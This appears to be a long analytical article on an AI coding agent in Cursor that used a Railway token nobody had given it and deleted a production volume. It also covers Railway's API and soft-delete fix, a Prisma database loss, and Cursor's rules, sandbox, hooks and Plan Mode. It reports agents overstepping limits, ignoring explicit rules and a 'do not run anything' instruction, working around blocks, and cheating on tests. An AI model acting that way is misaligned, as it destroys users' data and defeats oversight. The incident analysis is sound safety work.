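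The same page told users not to share such a token with anyone. Crane's statement that the creation process gave no warning can still be true, because the warning was in the manual and not necessarily on the screen. The warning was also fairly weak, since a reader told that the token covers "all your resources" could miss that it includes permission to destroy them. Nobody has said when Crane created the token, so the guide may have read differently at the time.

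Problems with the command-line tool also led to advice to use account tokens. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao had been using a workspace token, which the tool rejected. When told to use an account token, jjao replied, "I didn't realize there was a difference". In a thread started by erlloyd, jjao traced the same problem to having selected a workspace in the menu when the tool needed the field left blank. Another user, who was trying to automate releases from GitHub, was also told to use an account token.

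The problem continued after the deletion. In mid-2026, wuguishifu reported in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN returns "Unauthorized"* that a narrower token failed on `railway whoami`, which prints the name of the logged-in user, while an unrestricted one worked. Another user explained that narrower tokens can't run commands about the user. That makes some sense, since a workspace token doesn't represent a person. But `whoami` is also the obvious way to test a new token, so a developer who tries it may conclude that only the broadest type works.

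None of these users was managing domains. Railway's documentation says the tool accepts a project token for work within one project, through a separate setting called `RAILWAY_TOKEN`, so Crane could perhaps have used one. The threads still make Abdelwahab's concession more believable. Developers who tried a narrow token, got an error and switched to a broad one were doing what Anthropic had seen Opus 4.6 do with permissions.

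Railway had recognised before the deletion that users could give tokens the wrong permissions. Railway's *Changelog #0275* (2026), published on 30 January, announced an OAuth login for outside programs. Until then, Railway wrote, users had to create a token with the right scope, paste it into the other program and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". Railway's *Changelog #0284* (2026) announced an OAuth login for the command-line tool on 3 April, three weeks before the deletion. Neither update would have disabled a token already saved to a file. *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* notes that Railway's API tokens have no expiry date and recommends that the company offer one.

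### What Railway has changed since

Railway's first fix gave customers 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through the API. The company announced it a week after the deletion in *Changelog #0288* (2026), where it blamed a "long-lived account-scoped token" found on a developer's machine. The fix limits the damage from any stolen or misused token, whatever its scope, but the token would still work.

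Railway's documentation has become clearer. Its guide for developers now has a table of the recommended use for each token type, and calls the account token "the broadest scope". Its guide for AI agents advises choosing the narrowest token that does the job and never writing one into source code. *Access groups*, a newer page about a feature for controlling which colleagues can see which projects, tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. The page explains that such a token covers every project in the workspace, including any the person using it can't see.

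Railway still doesn't let users limit an API token to particular operations. brezzy1337, the user with the service-deletion problem, asked for tokens that could only read, only create, or only run commands on an approved list. In August 2026, dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, because an agent might delete production data. The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and that dimau should use Railway's MCP server and give the agent written instructions to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS had also given its agent written safety rules, which did not prevent the deletion.

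OAuth comes closer to what these users want. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, a program can request viewer, member or administrator access, and the user chooses which workspaces or projects to share. The program can't get more access than the user has. The access token expires after an hour, though a program with the user's permission can renew it. A copy left in a forgotten file would soon stop working, which is the main protection needed in a case like PocketOS's. Expiry would not stop an agent that used the token while it was still valid, because the deletion took only one request.

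With OAuth, the user can share a workspace or a project, but Railway's list of permissions has no option for sharing a single environment. If staging and production are in the same project, a program that can administer one can presumably administer the other. A project token is narrower because it applies to a single environment.

### The MCP server

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI programs to outside services. An MCP server gives an agent a fixed list of tools, such as "list my projects", so the agent doesn't have to write its own web requests. Railway promoted its MCP server, at mcp.railway.com, the day before the deletion. Crane warned customers against using it, saying it was built on the same permission system that had failed PocketOS.

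That was at least partly mistaken. Abdelwahab's post describes a server that uses OAuth, with short-lived tokens and nothing for the user to store on disk. None of the tools listed in the May version of Railway's documentation deletes a volume directly. One tool passes requests to Railway's own AI agent, which can do much more, but Abdelwahab writes that this agent prepares destructive changes for the user to review. He goes too far in concluding that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". PocketOS's agent never used the MCP server, and having the server available wouldn't have stopped an agent with shell access and a token on the disk from sending its own request.

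Railway has since changed the default and now recommends connecting a coding agent to the server through the command-line tool, which reuses the developer's existing login on that machine. Programs that can't run the tool can still use OAuth in the browser. Reusing the login is convenient and keeps long-lived tokens out of the code editor's settings, but the login session is on the developer's computer, where an agent with shell access can use it.

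Such an agent may no longer need to search for a token. According to Railway's documentation, a newer command in its command-line tool, `railway api`, lets anyone who is logged in send requests to Railway's API. The same login is enough to delete volumes, because the local version of Railway's MCP server uses the developer's login and includes a `remove_volume` tool, which shows a preview and requires confirmation first. The documentation also describes how to run any operation directly with `railway api`, so it is safest to assume that an agent on a logged-in machine can do whatever the developer can.

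Railway still advises customers to keep agents away from critical environments where possible. The server it recommends for connecting agents refuses project tokens, because Railway wants to know which user is responsible for each request. That is reasonable for billing and tracing mistakes, but it means customers can't use Railway's narrowest token with that server.

### Who was responsible for the stored token

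Crane's defence is that PocketOS didn't know a token for domains could delete production volumes. If it had known, Crane writes, "we would never have stored it". Crane thus concedes that a token with such powers should not have been in the file, but blames Railway for hiding them.

The Daily WTF answers that PocketOS was responsible for finding out what the token could do. After creating any credential, its writer first looks for a way to limit it, and if a service offers no way to do that, users have no reason to assume a limit exists. The writer adds that even a key used only for domain settings shouldn't be left unsecured. That seems right, because an agent with a token restricted to domains could still have removed the addresses rental firms used to reach PocketOS, cutting them off until someone restored them.

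Railway's customers divided the blame in much the same way. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply called the scope of the command-line tool's tokens "pretty dangerous". Another said customers would be fine as long as they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Both can be right, since limiting the token's scope or keeping it out of the file might each have prevented the deletion.

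PocketOS could have taken precautions that did not depend on Railway. It could have created a token when it needed to change a domain and deleted it afterwards, which Railway's settings page allows at any time. It could also have run the agent in a container, or under a separate user account, that had no access to the file. Both precautions take time, but the first would have taken only a few minutes per domain change.

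Nobody at PocketOS told the agent to use that token, so Crane's "it found it" correctly describes an agent acting without authorisation. Cooper's "granted" better describes the security position, because an agent that can read a token and send web requests can do whatever the token allows, whether or not anyone intended it. A company planning its defences has to account for every secret the agent can reach.

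In emails to The Register, Crane accepted part of the responsibility. Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript, went further and argued that the errors were human. His view fits the token well, because the deletion depended on people's decisions about how Railway's tokens would work, which type to create and where to keep it. But it leaves out the agent's decision to use a credential that nobody had given it, which a careful human contractor would probably not have made.

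That decision was also foreseeable. Anthropic had published the GitHub and Slack cases in February, and anyone who had read them could have guessed that Opus 4.6 might use a token it could reach. But those cases take up a few lines in a system card of more than 200 pages, and a small company choosing a model from a menu in Cursor was unlikely to see them.

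## How the deletion call reached production instead of staging

Once the agent had a token, it needed only a volume's ID to delete that volume through Railway. The deletion command has no environment field, so it was not limited to staging even though the agent was working on a staging task.

### What the command contained

The command that Crane published begins with the address of Railway's API. Railway uses GraphQL, in which every request goes to one address and the request body specifies what to do. Requests to list volumes and to delete one therefore go to the same address, whichever environment they concern. The token comes next, followed by the instruction, `mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`. A mutation is any operation that changes something, including renaming a volume.

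jason-tan-swe, in *Railway GraphQL Collection*, reproduces Railway's list of API commands, in which `volumeDelete` takes the volume's ID and nothing else. This settles a small doubt about Crane's text. Other users' requests to Railway include a line that labels the body as JSON, a common data format, and Crane's version doesn't. Railway's server may not need the line, or Crane may have trimmed the command before posting it. Either way, no missing line could have told `volumeDelete` to act only on staging.

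On a developer's own disk, working in the staging folder gives some protection, because a command to delete the folder `data` removes only the one in the current directory. A request to Railway's API has no current directory, so it acts on whatever the ID in the request refers to.

### How volumes relate to environments

Railway's API distinguishes a volume, which belongs to a project, from a volume instance. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* defines a volume instance as a "volume in a specific environment". Each instance has its own size and data.

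One volume can have instances in several environments. In *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, mattijsdp quotes Railway's description of the command that creates volumes. A caller can name one environment, choose none, or leave the field out, which "will deploy to all environments". Leaving the field out had stopped working, and a Railway engineer explained that this option had caused "unsafe edge-cases". The engineer restored it after another user pointed out that a tool for automating Railway project setup relied on it.

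Railway's own code also suggests that a volume ID can belong to more than one environment. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, a post by Abdelwahab from before the incident, shows a function that looks up an instance by both its volume ID and environment ID. The function probably wouldn't need both if each volume ID belonged to a single environment.

One volume ID can cover both staging and production, although their data is separate. When customers have asked about this on Railway's forum, the replies have covered the data but not the ID. In *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, serendipity-sws had duplicated production to make staging and wanted to remove staging's unused copy of the database. A Railway employee replied that "each environment's volume is independent" and that production's data would be safe. In another thread, *Fried-Rice*,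 a user similarly reassured aharrell about a cloned environment.

Both answers are about removing something from one environment, but `volumeDelete` takes only the volume's ID. Abdelwahab describes Railway going through all the matching instances and deleting them one by one. If two environments shared the ID, both instances would presumably match.

Some other commands in the API can be limited to one environment. The command that updates a volume instance accepts an environment ID, but it changes every instance if the caller omits the ID. The API also has a slower deletion method, which Railway's support bot explained to aharrell. The caller stages the removal as a change to an environment, then sends a second command with the environment's ID to apply it. An agent using this method would have had to specify an environment before anything was deleted.

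### How the agent could have hit the wrong volume

Railway confirms that the deleted volume was a production volume, but neither Railway nor Crane has explained how the agent came to send the volume's ID. Three explanations fit the public facts.

Staging and production may have shared a volume ID. If so, the agent could have looked up staging's volume correctly and still deleted production's data.

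Alternatively, the two environments had separate volumes and the agent picked the wrong one. The token gave it access to both, and their names may not have shown which environment each belonged to. For example, *Phantom volume visible in CLI but not in dashboard*, a complaint on Railway's forum, lists a database volume called `postgres-volume-87Fp`.

Another possibility is that staging was set up to use production's database. Railway defines a volume instance as belonging to one environment, so staging could not have mounted production's disk directly. But an application can connect to any database it can reach if it has the address and password. If someone had copied production's database address into staging's settings and left staging's password there, the login would have failed. An agent tracing that failure to the database and then to its volume would have ended up at production. This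 would also explain the credential mismatch, but nobody involved has suggested it.

| Explanation | What the agent got wrong | What would have happened to staging's own volume | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared volume ID | How far the deletion would reach | Deleted too | Railway's records show two instances under the deleted ID |
| Production's ID picked by mistake | Which volume the ID referred to | Unharmed | The session log shows a different ID for staging's volume |
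| Staging connected to production's database | Which database staging was using | Unharmed, if staging had one | Staging's settings contain production's address |

The agent's written explanation slightly supports a shared ID, because in it the agent describes guessing wrongly how far the deletion would reach. The agent also wrote that it hadn't checked whether environments shared the ID, but it didn't report finding that they did, so it may have been speculating.

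Railway could confirm or rule out a shared ID by looking up the deleted volume. Crane could probably settle the rest by publishing the part of the session log where the agent obtained the ID. Neither has done so in writing, and Crane's post doesn't mention whether staging lost its data too. The screen recording linked from *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* may show some of this.

Before deleting the volume, the agent could have run `railway volume list`, which prints the environment, mount path and storage in use. If the agent had picked a production ID by mistake, this would probably have revealed it. The command might not have revealed an ID shared by staging and production, because a listing for staging would show the volume under staging. To detect that, the agent would have needed to query the API for all of the volume's instances, which it could have done with the same token.

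### What the nine seconds may measure

Crane doesn't explain where the nine-second figure comes from. The most likely source is the session log, if it recorded when the command started and finished.

A simple web request usually returns in under a second. Nine seconds would make sense if Railway's servers finished the deletion before replying. Abdelwahab describes a deletion process in which Railway disconnects the services that use the volume, finds the machine that holds it, destroys the data and then updates its own records. The nine seconds could also include the time Cursor took to start the command and return the result to the model. Or it could be the time between two log entries, with more than one step in between.

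A slower deletion would hardly have helped, although headlines about the nine seconds imply that speed was the problem. Someone watching could have stopped the agent before it sent the request. After that, Railway's API offered no way to cancel the deletion, and closing Cursor would probably not have stopped it once it was running on Railway's servers.

### The pause that only the dashboard had

Railway already let customers cancel deletions, but only if they used the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0230* (March 2025) announced a hold period for deleted projects, to protect users who clicked delete on the wrong one. Railway later added one for volumes.

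Abdelwahab's earlier post explains how this works. A user who deletes a volume in the dashboard creates a staged change to a particular environment. When the user applies the change, the server checks that the user can access that environment and is an administrator, and requires a second login factor if the user has set one up. Railway then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. Railway restores the volume if someone cancels in that time, and otherwise destroys the data.

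According to Abdelwahab, the function that starts this process instead deleted immediately if the delay was switched off, or if the request lacked a user or the ID of a staged change. A direct call to `volumeDelete` involves no staged change, so this rule may be why the deletion ran immediately, though Railway has not said so. If so, the default was poor, because missing information in a deletion request is a good reason to wait.

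### The same loss eleven days earlier

On 13 April 2026, another Railway customer lost a production database through the same command. According to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a PostgreSQL service couldn't start because two volumes were mounted at the same path. antjanlaban tried to fix the conflict by deleting one with `volumeDelete`, but deleted the one with the production data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent.

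A Railway employee replied that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". The employee said that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The employee also quoted the warning in Railway's API documentation that the command permanently deletes the volume and its data. antjanlaban had asked for any infrastructure-level copy from before the deletion, but the employee didn't offer one.

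As at PocketOS, a fairly small fault was blocking work, and the person tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which turned out to be the wrong one. People can evidently make this mistake without an agent, and the API gave this person no more protection than it gave PocketOS.

Railway's first response to Crane also looks odd. Cooper replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves, and Abdelwahab later mentioned that Railway runs them on its own AI agent, the chat assistant in its dashboard. Cooper may have assumed that this assistant had deleted the volume, which would explain the remark. Those tests would not have covered a Cursor agent that sent its own request to the API.

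Cooper may instead have believed that every deletion on Railway had an undo period. If so, the chief executive didn't know about a gap that support staff had explained to a customer less than two weeks earlier. Either way, the deletion was possible, and Railway's documentation described it.

Four days after the deletion, Railway's position had changed. Abdelwahab wrote that "our API honored" the agent's request as it would any other. He also called the command a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API that Railway keeps for existing users. But the documentation listed `volumeDelete` as the ordinary way to delete a volume, with no suggestion that developers should use something else.

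### Whether an API should run every authenticated request

Abdelwahab defends the API's behaviour as a contract with people who write automated scripts. When a developer authenticates and sends a command, the command runs. Suppose a script creates a test database every night, runs some checks and deletes the database. If Railway started requiring confirmation, nobody would be there to give it. The script would fail, and unused databases would accumulate, adding to the customer's bill.

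Like Railway, other cloud companies run API commands to delete volumes without asking for confirmation. DigitalOcean's *pydo.volumes.delete()* (2026) describes a request that destroys a volume's data and takes only the volume's ID. The equivalent command in Akamai's *Delete a volume* "cannot be undone". A reader commented at The Daily WTF that Amazon's cloud service often makes users type "delete" on its website but doesn't enforce this in its API.

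But Akamai's command needs a token with permission to change volumes. Obeying every authenticated request is safer when each token permits only what its owner intended. PocketOS's token permitted everything, so Railway could infer very little about what PocketOS wanted from the fact that the request was authenticated.

Crane calls the API's behaviour "indefensible in 2026". His post lists checks Railway could have made, including a typed confirmation, a warning that a named service was using the volume, a rate limit on destructive operations, and a restriction to one environment. His main demand is a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and his suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email.

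Typing the name would offer little protection, because an agent that can look up a volume's ID can also look up its name. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post for the database-tool company Prisma, describes the same weakness in command-line tools. When a warning blocks an automated run, the error message often includes the option that skips the warning, and the agent adds it. Approval by text message or email is much stronger, provided the agent can't read the messages. It would also break the nightly script unless Railway exempted some deletions, such as those in test environments.

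Checking whether the volume is in use would disrupt scripts less. Daytona, which rents out isolated environments for running code, has its API reject requests to delete a volume while any of those environments is using it. PocketOS's volume held a live database, so a similar rule would probably have blocked the agent's first attempt, but the agent could then have disconnected the volume and tried again. The Daily WTF commenter raises this objection to Amazon's deletion protection, which a user has to switch off before deleting something. An agent whose credentials allow both steps needs only two requests. Still, an error message identifying the volume as in use by the production database would have given the agent information it apparently lacked.

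Requiring an environment ID would have addressed PocketOS's problem most directly. If the agent had sent staging's environment ID along with the volume ID, Railway could have deleted only staging's instance, or refused because the volume had no instance there. Scripts would need only a small change, since their authors know which environment they mean. Railway already accepts an environment ID when a caller updates a volume instance, but it would have to require one for deletions, because an optional field would not help a caller who doesn't realise that the environment matters.

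### Railway's soft delete

Railway left the deletion command unchanged but delayed the deletion. By the Tuesday after the incident, API deletions could be undone for 48 hours. A Railway employee told sungkhum that the fix moved `volumeDelete` onto the dashboard's existing process. The change took at most four days, which makes it harder to excuse Railway for not making it after the loss on 13 April.

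With a soft delete, scripts can still delete a volume without a confirmation prompt. The command returns success, and the system delays only the destruction of the data. Some storage systems have long worked this way. According to Lenovo's *Protection against accidental volume deletion*, one of the company's products keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default.

The delay confuses people who expect the volume to disappear immediately. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, posted in August 2026, meirelon reported trying five ways to remove an old database volume. The API returned `{"volumeDelete": true}`, but the volume was still there. Railway's support bot explained that the deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour window. meirelon accepted this and suggested that the success message mention the delay. The thread is also evidence that the protection works for direct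 API calls.

Railway hasn't fully updated its instructions. A later copy of its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still warns that the command will "permanently delete" the volume. The outdated warning might usefully make an agent more cautious, but a customer who has just deleted a volume by mistake could read it and give up on data that is still recoverable.

If the delay had existed in April, Crane could probably have restored the volume that afternoon, because he alerted Railway within ten minutes. PocketOS would presumably still have gone down for a while. The delay offers less protection for a database that nobody checks over a long weekend, because an administrator has to notice the problem or read Railway's email within two days.

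In its announcement, Railway wrote that an "overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip". Abdelwahab went further and wrote that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is true only of deleting a volume, because an agent with the database's password can still delete every table on it.

According to its current documentation, Railway's command-line tool blocks AI agents from deleting a single file from a volume. The documentation lists no such restriction for deleting the whole volume, and the caller can skip confirmation with `--yes`. The difference may be deliberate, because the customer can undo a volume deletion for 48 hours.

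### An Opus 5 agent and a Supabase database

On 28 July 2026, a developer lost a production database (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1676*, 2026). A delay on volume deletion would not have prevented the loss. The developer was using Claude Code on a personal website whose database ran on Supabase, a hosting service. The agent was running Claude Opus 5, which had just achieved the best audit results Anthropic had reported so far.

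*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on the developer's post on Reddit. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure through migrations, which are files that each describe one change to the tables. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and passed the production database's address as `--shadow-database-url`.

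Prisma uses a disposable "shadow database" to replay a project's migrations and work out what the real database should look like. According to Madden, Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Prisma therefore erased production and began rebuilding its tables from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the data from backups and other sources.

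Madden argues that such losses are failures of the tools, not the agents. Prisma has an obvious interest in this argument, since the post promotes a new version that needs no shadow database. But the argument is also an admission about Prisma's older versions, and it fits this case fairly well, because a command with "diff" in its name should not be able to empty a database because of one wrong address.

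Both agents used production where only a test system would have been safe, but they probably misunderstood different things. PocketOS's agent meant to delete a volume and was wrong about what the deletion would affect. The Opus 5 agent may not have meant to delete anything. Antipov writes in one place that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment, and in another that Prisma treated production as one. If the second version is right, the agent may have known which database it was using but not that the option would erase it.

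The developer in the July incident had given the Opus 5 agent access to production, whereas PocketOS's agent found a token that nobody had offered it. The Opus 5 agent also stopped soon after its mistake, checked the damage and told the developer that it was to blame. This is a counterexample to Abdelwahab's claim that an agent that makes a mistake "tends to keep going".

A person approving each of the PocketOS agent's commands would have seen the word "delete", but nothing to show that the volume was in production. In the Prisma case, the developer might have recognised production's address in the command, but could not have told from it that anything would be deleted.

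## Why Cursor's rules and approval settings did not stop the call

A language model can send a web request only through the program around it, in this case Cursor. The model writes a command, and Cursor determines whether to run it. Safeguards can be written instructions or enforced limits. The model reads written instructions before it writes a command, but it may fail to follow them. Enforced limits are checks that the program applies regardless of what the model writes.

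Cursor's documentation page *LLM Safety and Controls* makes the same distinction. On 10 May 2026, 16 days after the deletion, it described rules as "suggestions, not guarantees" and told customers to back any essential rule with an enforced limit.

Crane reaches much the same conclusion, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". But he also writes that "both safeguards failed simultaneously", referring to Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules. Both are written instructions to the same model, so they are less independent than his phrase suggests. If the model tended to act first and check later, a single lapse could violate both.

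### The two rules the agent quoted

When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted two rules. One was "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", which presumably came from PocketOS's project rules, since a software vendor is unlikely to have written it. The other began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and allowed them only if the user explicitly requested them. The agent attributed this rule to its "system rules", which suggests Cursor's system prompt. Crane doesn't match each rule to its source, but confirms that the wording is consistent with Cursor's prompt and PocketOS's own rules.

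The rule against guessing is general and only helps if the model recognises that it is guessing. According to its explanation, the agent assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. An assumption like that can seem too obvious to check. A rule requiring a specific check, such as looking up a volume's environments before changing it, would have been easier to follow.

The second rule, by contrast, is too narrow. Read literally, it covers commands in Git, the program most developers use to record the history of their code, but not a web request to a cloud provider. Its two examples are a force push, which can overwrite the shared history, and a hard reset, which discards changes that haven't been recorded. Crane later shortens the rule to "don't run destructive operations", which is much broader than the text the agent quoted.

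The rule's literal wording is a poor excuse for the model. A developer told not to force-push without permission would understand that deleting a database was also off limits, and the agent made this connection when Crane questioned it. The main advantage of a written instruction over a simple filter is that the reader can apply it to cases the writer didn't list.

The rule's wording matters more for the complaint against Cursor. A rule about git protects code, so it isn't evidence that Cursor had told the model to leave customers' servers and storage alone. A rule that named cloud resources might also have worked better, though nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

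The rules are unlikely to have dropped out of the model's input during a long session. Cursor adds the applicable rules to the input before every request, so they should have been there when the model wrote the deletion command.

### How far instructions restrain Opus 4.6

Anthropic measured the effect of an instruction by repeating its test on impossible coding problems with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The prompt asked for a general solution, forbade the model to write code that only handled the test cases, and told it to report any problem that was unreasonable. Anthropic published these cheating rates:

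| Model | Minimal guidance | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

The instruction prevented just over half of Opus 4.6's cheating, a large effect for a few sentences of text. But the model still cheated on 23% of the problems, even though the prompt named the forbidden behaviour and gave it an honest alternative. The rules that PocketOS's agent quoted were less specific, and cheating on a programming problem is different from deleting a volume, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often the agent would break PocketOS's rules.

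Instructions worked less well in the screen-control tests described earlier, where Opus 4.6 worked around blocked tasks even when the system prompt discouraged it. Anthropic calls this concerning and notes that previous models had not done so. In some runs, the system prompt told the model to use only the graphical interface, but when a web page was broken, the model frequently ran its own JavaScript or used an API that the page had exposed by accident. The PocketOS agent similarly met an obstacle and turned to an API it happened to be able to reach.

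The results were better in Anthropic's broad test of realistic coding scenarios, where extra prompting to follow instructions and check with the user when uncertain improved most scores slightly and the safety score noticeably. This test is the closest of these to PocketOS's work, so the company was probably right to write safety rules, even though they failed that afternoon.

Anthropic's staff also saw Opus 4.6 ignore a clear written warning. To use an internal tool in an unsupported way, the model had to write out and set an option whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`, and it did so.

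### What Cursor's settings would have done with the command

Cursor's *Terminal*, another documentation page from 10 May, lists three modes for running an agent's commands. "Ask Every Time" shows each command to the user and waits. "Run Everything" runs them all without asking. "Run in Sandbox" runs commands automatically where it can, in a restricted environment where they can read files across the computer but change only those in the project and temporary folders.

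The sandbox also restricts network access. By default, a sandboxed command can reach only the addresses the user has listed and those on a list Cursor supplies, which are mostly software download sites. Cursor's list doesn't include `backboard.railway.app`, the address in the agent's command, so curl would have failed to reach Railway from the default sandbox. Cursor would then have asked the user whether to skip the command, run it without the sandbox, or add it to an allowlist of commands that run without asking in future.

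Cursor's documentation is inconsistent about the default for terminal commands. *Agent Security* says they need the user's approval, while *Terminal* says they run automatically in the sandbox. The difference hardly matters for the PocketOS command, because Cursor would have asked for approval before the first attempt under the first default and after that attempt failed under the second.

| Setting | Effect on the agent's curl command |
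|---|---|
| Ask Every Time | Cursor shows the command and waits |
| Run in Sandbox, with the default network limits | The request fails, and Cursor asks whether to run it outside the sandbox |
| Run in Sandbox, with all network access allowed | The request goes through |
| curl on the command allowlist | The request goes through |
| Run Everything | The request goes through |

These pages date from shortly after the deletion, but they probably describe the April settings too, because the earliest change in Cursor's later list of updates to these modes is from 22 May. PocketOS may have been running an older version of Cursor.

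Neither Crane nor Cursor has published PocketOS's settings. Either somebody approved the command, somebody had loosened the settings so that it could run without approval, or Cursor did not work as documented. Crane criticises Cursor at length but doesn't claim that it failed to show an approval prompt when it should have. That weakly suggests that PocketOS had turned such prompts off, or at least wasn't expecting one.

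A user can loosen the settings without deliberately deciding to trust the agent with production. For example, the agent needed the volume's ID and may have requested it from Railway with an earlier curl command. That request would have failed in the sandbox too. A user who then added curl to the allowlist to let a harmless lookup through might also have approved the deletion in advance. Nobody has reported that this happened at PocketOS.

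Cursor warned users never to choose Run Everything, and described the allowlist as "best-effort" and not a security guarantee. But users like PocketOS have a strong incentive to let the agent act without asking for approval. Cursor acknowledges that approving every action "significantly slows down the development experience" and that most teams prefer automatic blocking.

Cursor's default settings would not have interrupted the search for the token. Cursor lets an agent read files and search code without approval, and acknowledges in its documentation that there is "no security boundary" between a local agent and the user's account. Customers can list files for the agent to ignore, but Cursor calls this a convenience and recommends file permissions or encryption for real protection.

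Some of Cursor's other protections were less relevant than their names suggest. File-Deletion Protection stops an agent from automatically deleting files, presumably those on the developer's computer, and the PocketOS command deleted nothing there. External-File Protection covers the agent's editing tools but not terminal commands, according to Cursor's reply in the forum thread *Critical incident*. A user had reported there that an agent left its project and deleted the local Documents folder, and Cursor called the problem "a known issue".

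### Hooks and the "Destructive Guardrails"

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. That name doesn't appear in *LLM Safety and Controls*, *Terminal* or *Agent Security*. The passage may be about a feature called hooks, which resembles the description.

A hook is a small program that the customer writes or installs. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, Cursor can pass each terminal command to a hook before running it, and the hook returns an instruction to allow the command, refuse it or ask the user. The customer can restrict a hook to commands that contain certain words. Cursor's example matches commands containing `curl`, `wget` or `nc`, three programs that communicate over a network, and would have matched the PocketOS command.

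A hook that matched `volumeDelete` would have been more precise and taken only a few lines. But PocketOS would have had to anticipate the danger, and it didn't know that the token on its disk could delete volumes. A general hook for curl would have required less foresight, but it would also have interrupted harmless requests.

A hook could not easily have recognised that the volume was in production. Another of Cursor's example hooks guards Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and asks for approval when a command would change an environment named `prod` or `production`. It finds the name in the command or in a file the command uses. With only a volume ID, a hook would have needed to query Railway to find out which environment the volume belonged to. Railway had that information but, unlike Cursor, did not have the user's request to the agent.

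Crane's case for enforcing limits in the services that agents call, such as Railway's API and its token system, is only partly convincing. Checks there protect customers whatever tool sends the request, and Railway can tell when a volume belongs to production. But only a check on Cursor's side could have detected that a task about staging credentials had turned into a deletion nobody requested.

Hooks can also scan a file before the agent reads it. Cursor's example hook blocks files containing GitHub keys, which it recognises by their opening letters. A similar scan for Railway's tokens might block many harmless files, because the tokens are easy to confuse with project IDs. A scan for the name `RAILWAY_API_TOKEN` could have worked if PocketOS's file used that name.

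If a hook crashes or takes too long, Cursor runs the command anyway unless the customer has changed the `failClosed` setting. This default is sensible for a hook that tidies code but bad for one meant to prevent data loss.

### Plan Mode

Crane also cites the read-only Plan Mode, but doesn't claim that PocketOS was using it. Cursor's *Plan Mode*, as it stood on 10 May, describes the feature as a way to organise work. The agent studies the code, asks questions and writes a plan, which the user can edit before telling the agent to build it. The page recommends the mode for complex features and ordinary Agent mode for quick changes. It contains no guarantee that Cursor will block every other action while the agent is planning.

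The forum thread *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* describes the failure that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. A user had Claude Opus 4.5 working on a testing system spread over two remote machines. The agent mistook some folders for outdated local copies and deleted them, although git was tracking their contents. About 70 files went missing on each machine. The agent's attempts to repair the damage left the machines with conflicting histories and duplicate processes.

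The user then told the agent to get everything ready and "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged this, then shut down processes and tried to start others. In Crane's summary, the agent deleted files after this instruction, but in the thread the deletions come before it. Most of the detail comes from an incident report the agent wrote at the user's request, which the user called "a decent job". The user also said that most, but not all, of the damage happened in Plan Mode.

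According to the agent's report, its Plan Mode instructions were that it "MUST NOT make any edits" or use tools that could change anything. If that is accurate, at least part of the mode's protection was a written instruction. An enforced limit would have blocked the commands even after the model sent them.

The employee called the problem "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", but also asked the user to confirm that the Plan Mode indicator had been on, so Cursor had not yet confirmed the user's report. The reply still shows that Cursor thought its software should enforce the restriction.

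The employee distinguished this case from an earlier one, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*. The user in that case reported that Cursor left Plan Mode without being told to and carried out a half-finished plan, creating almost 50 unwanted files. In that kind of failure, the model may be correctly following the wrong instructions from the program.

Cursor had not eliminated the second problem by the time of the PocketOS deletion. In *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a thread online by 29 April 2026, a user reported that Opus 4.6 had switched from Plan Mode to Agent mode and begun damaging files. The model had received a message that Cursor had rejected the switch, then another that it was now in Agent mode. Cursor replied that this was "a class of bug we're already tracking" and mentioned several similar reports from the preceding weeks,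 but gave no date for a fix. As a workaround, it suggested turning off automatic switching and adding "stay in plan mode" to messages, which uses a written instruction to make up for a faulty enforced limit.

These cases support Crane's complaint that Cursor's safeguards were unreliable in the months before the deletion. They probably aren't relevant to the PocketOS call, because Cursor recommends Agent mode for jobs like a small repair in staging.

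### What a person's approval is worth

If Cursor did show somebody at PocketOS the command, that person probably approved it quickly. The best available figures are for Claude Code, which asks for permission in a similar way. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in March, and the rate had reached 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

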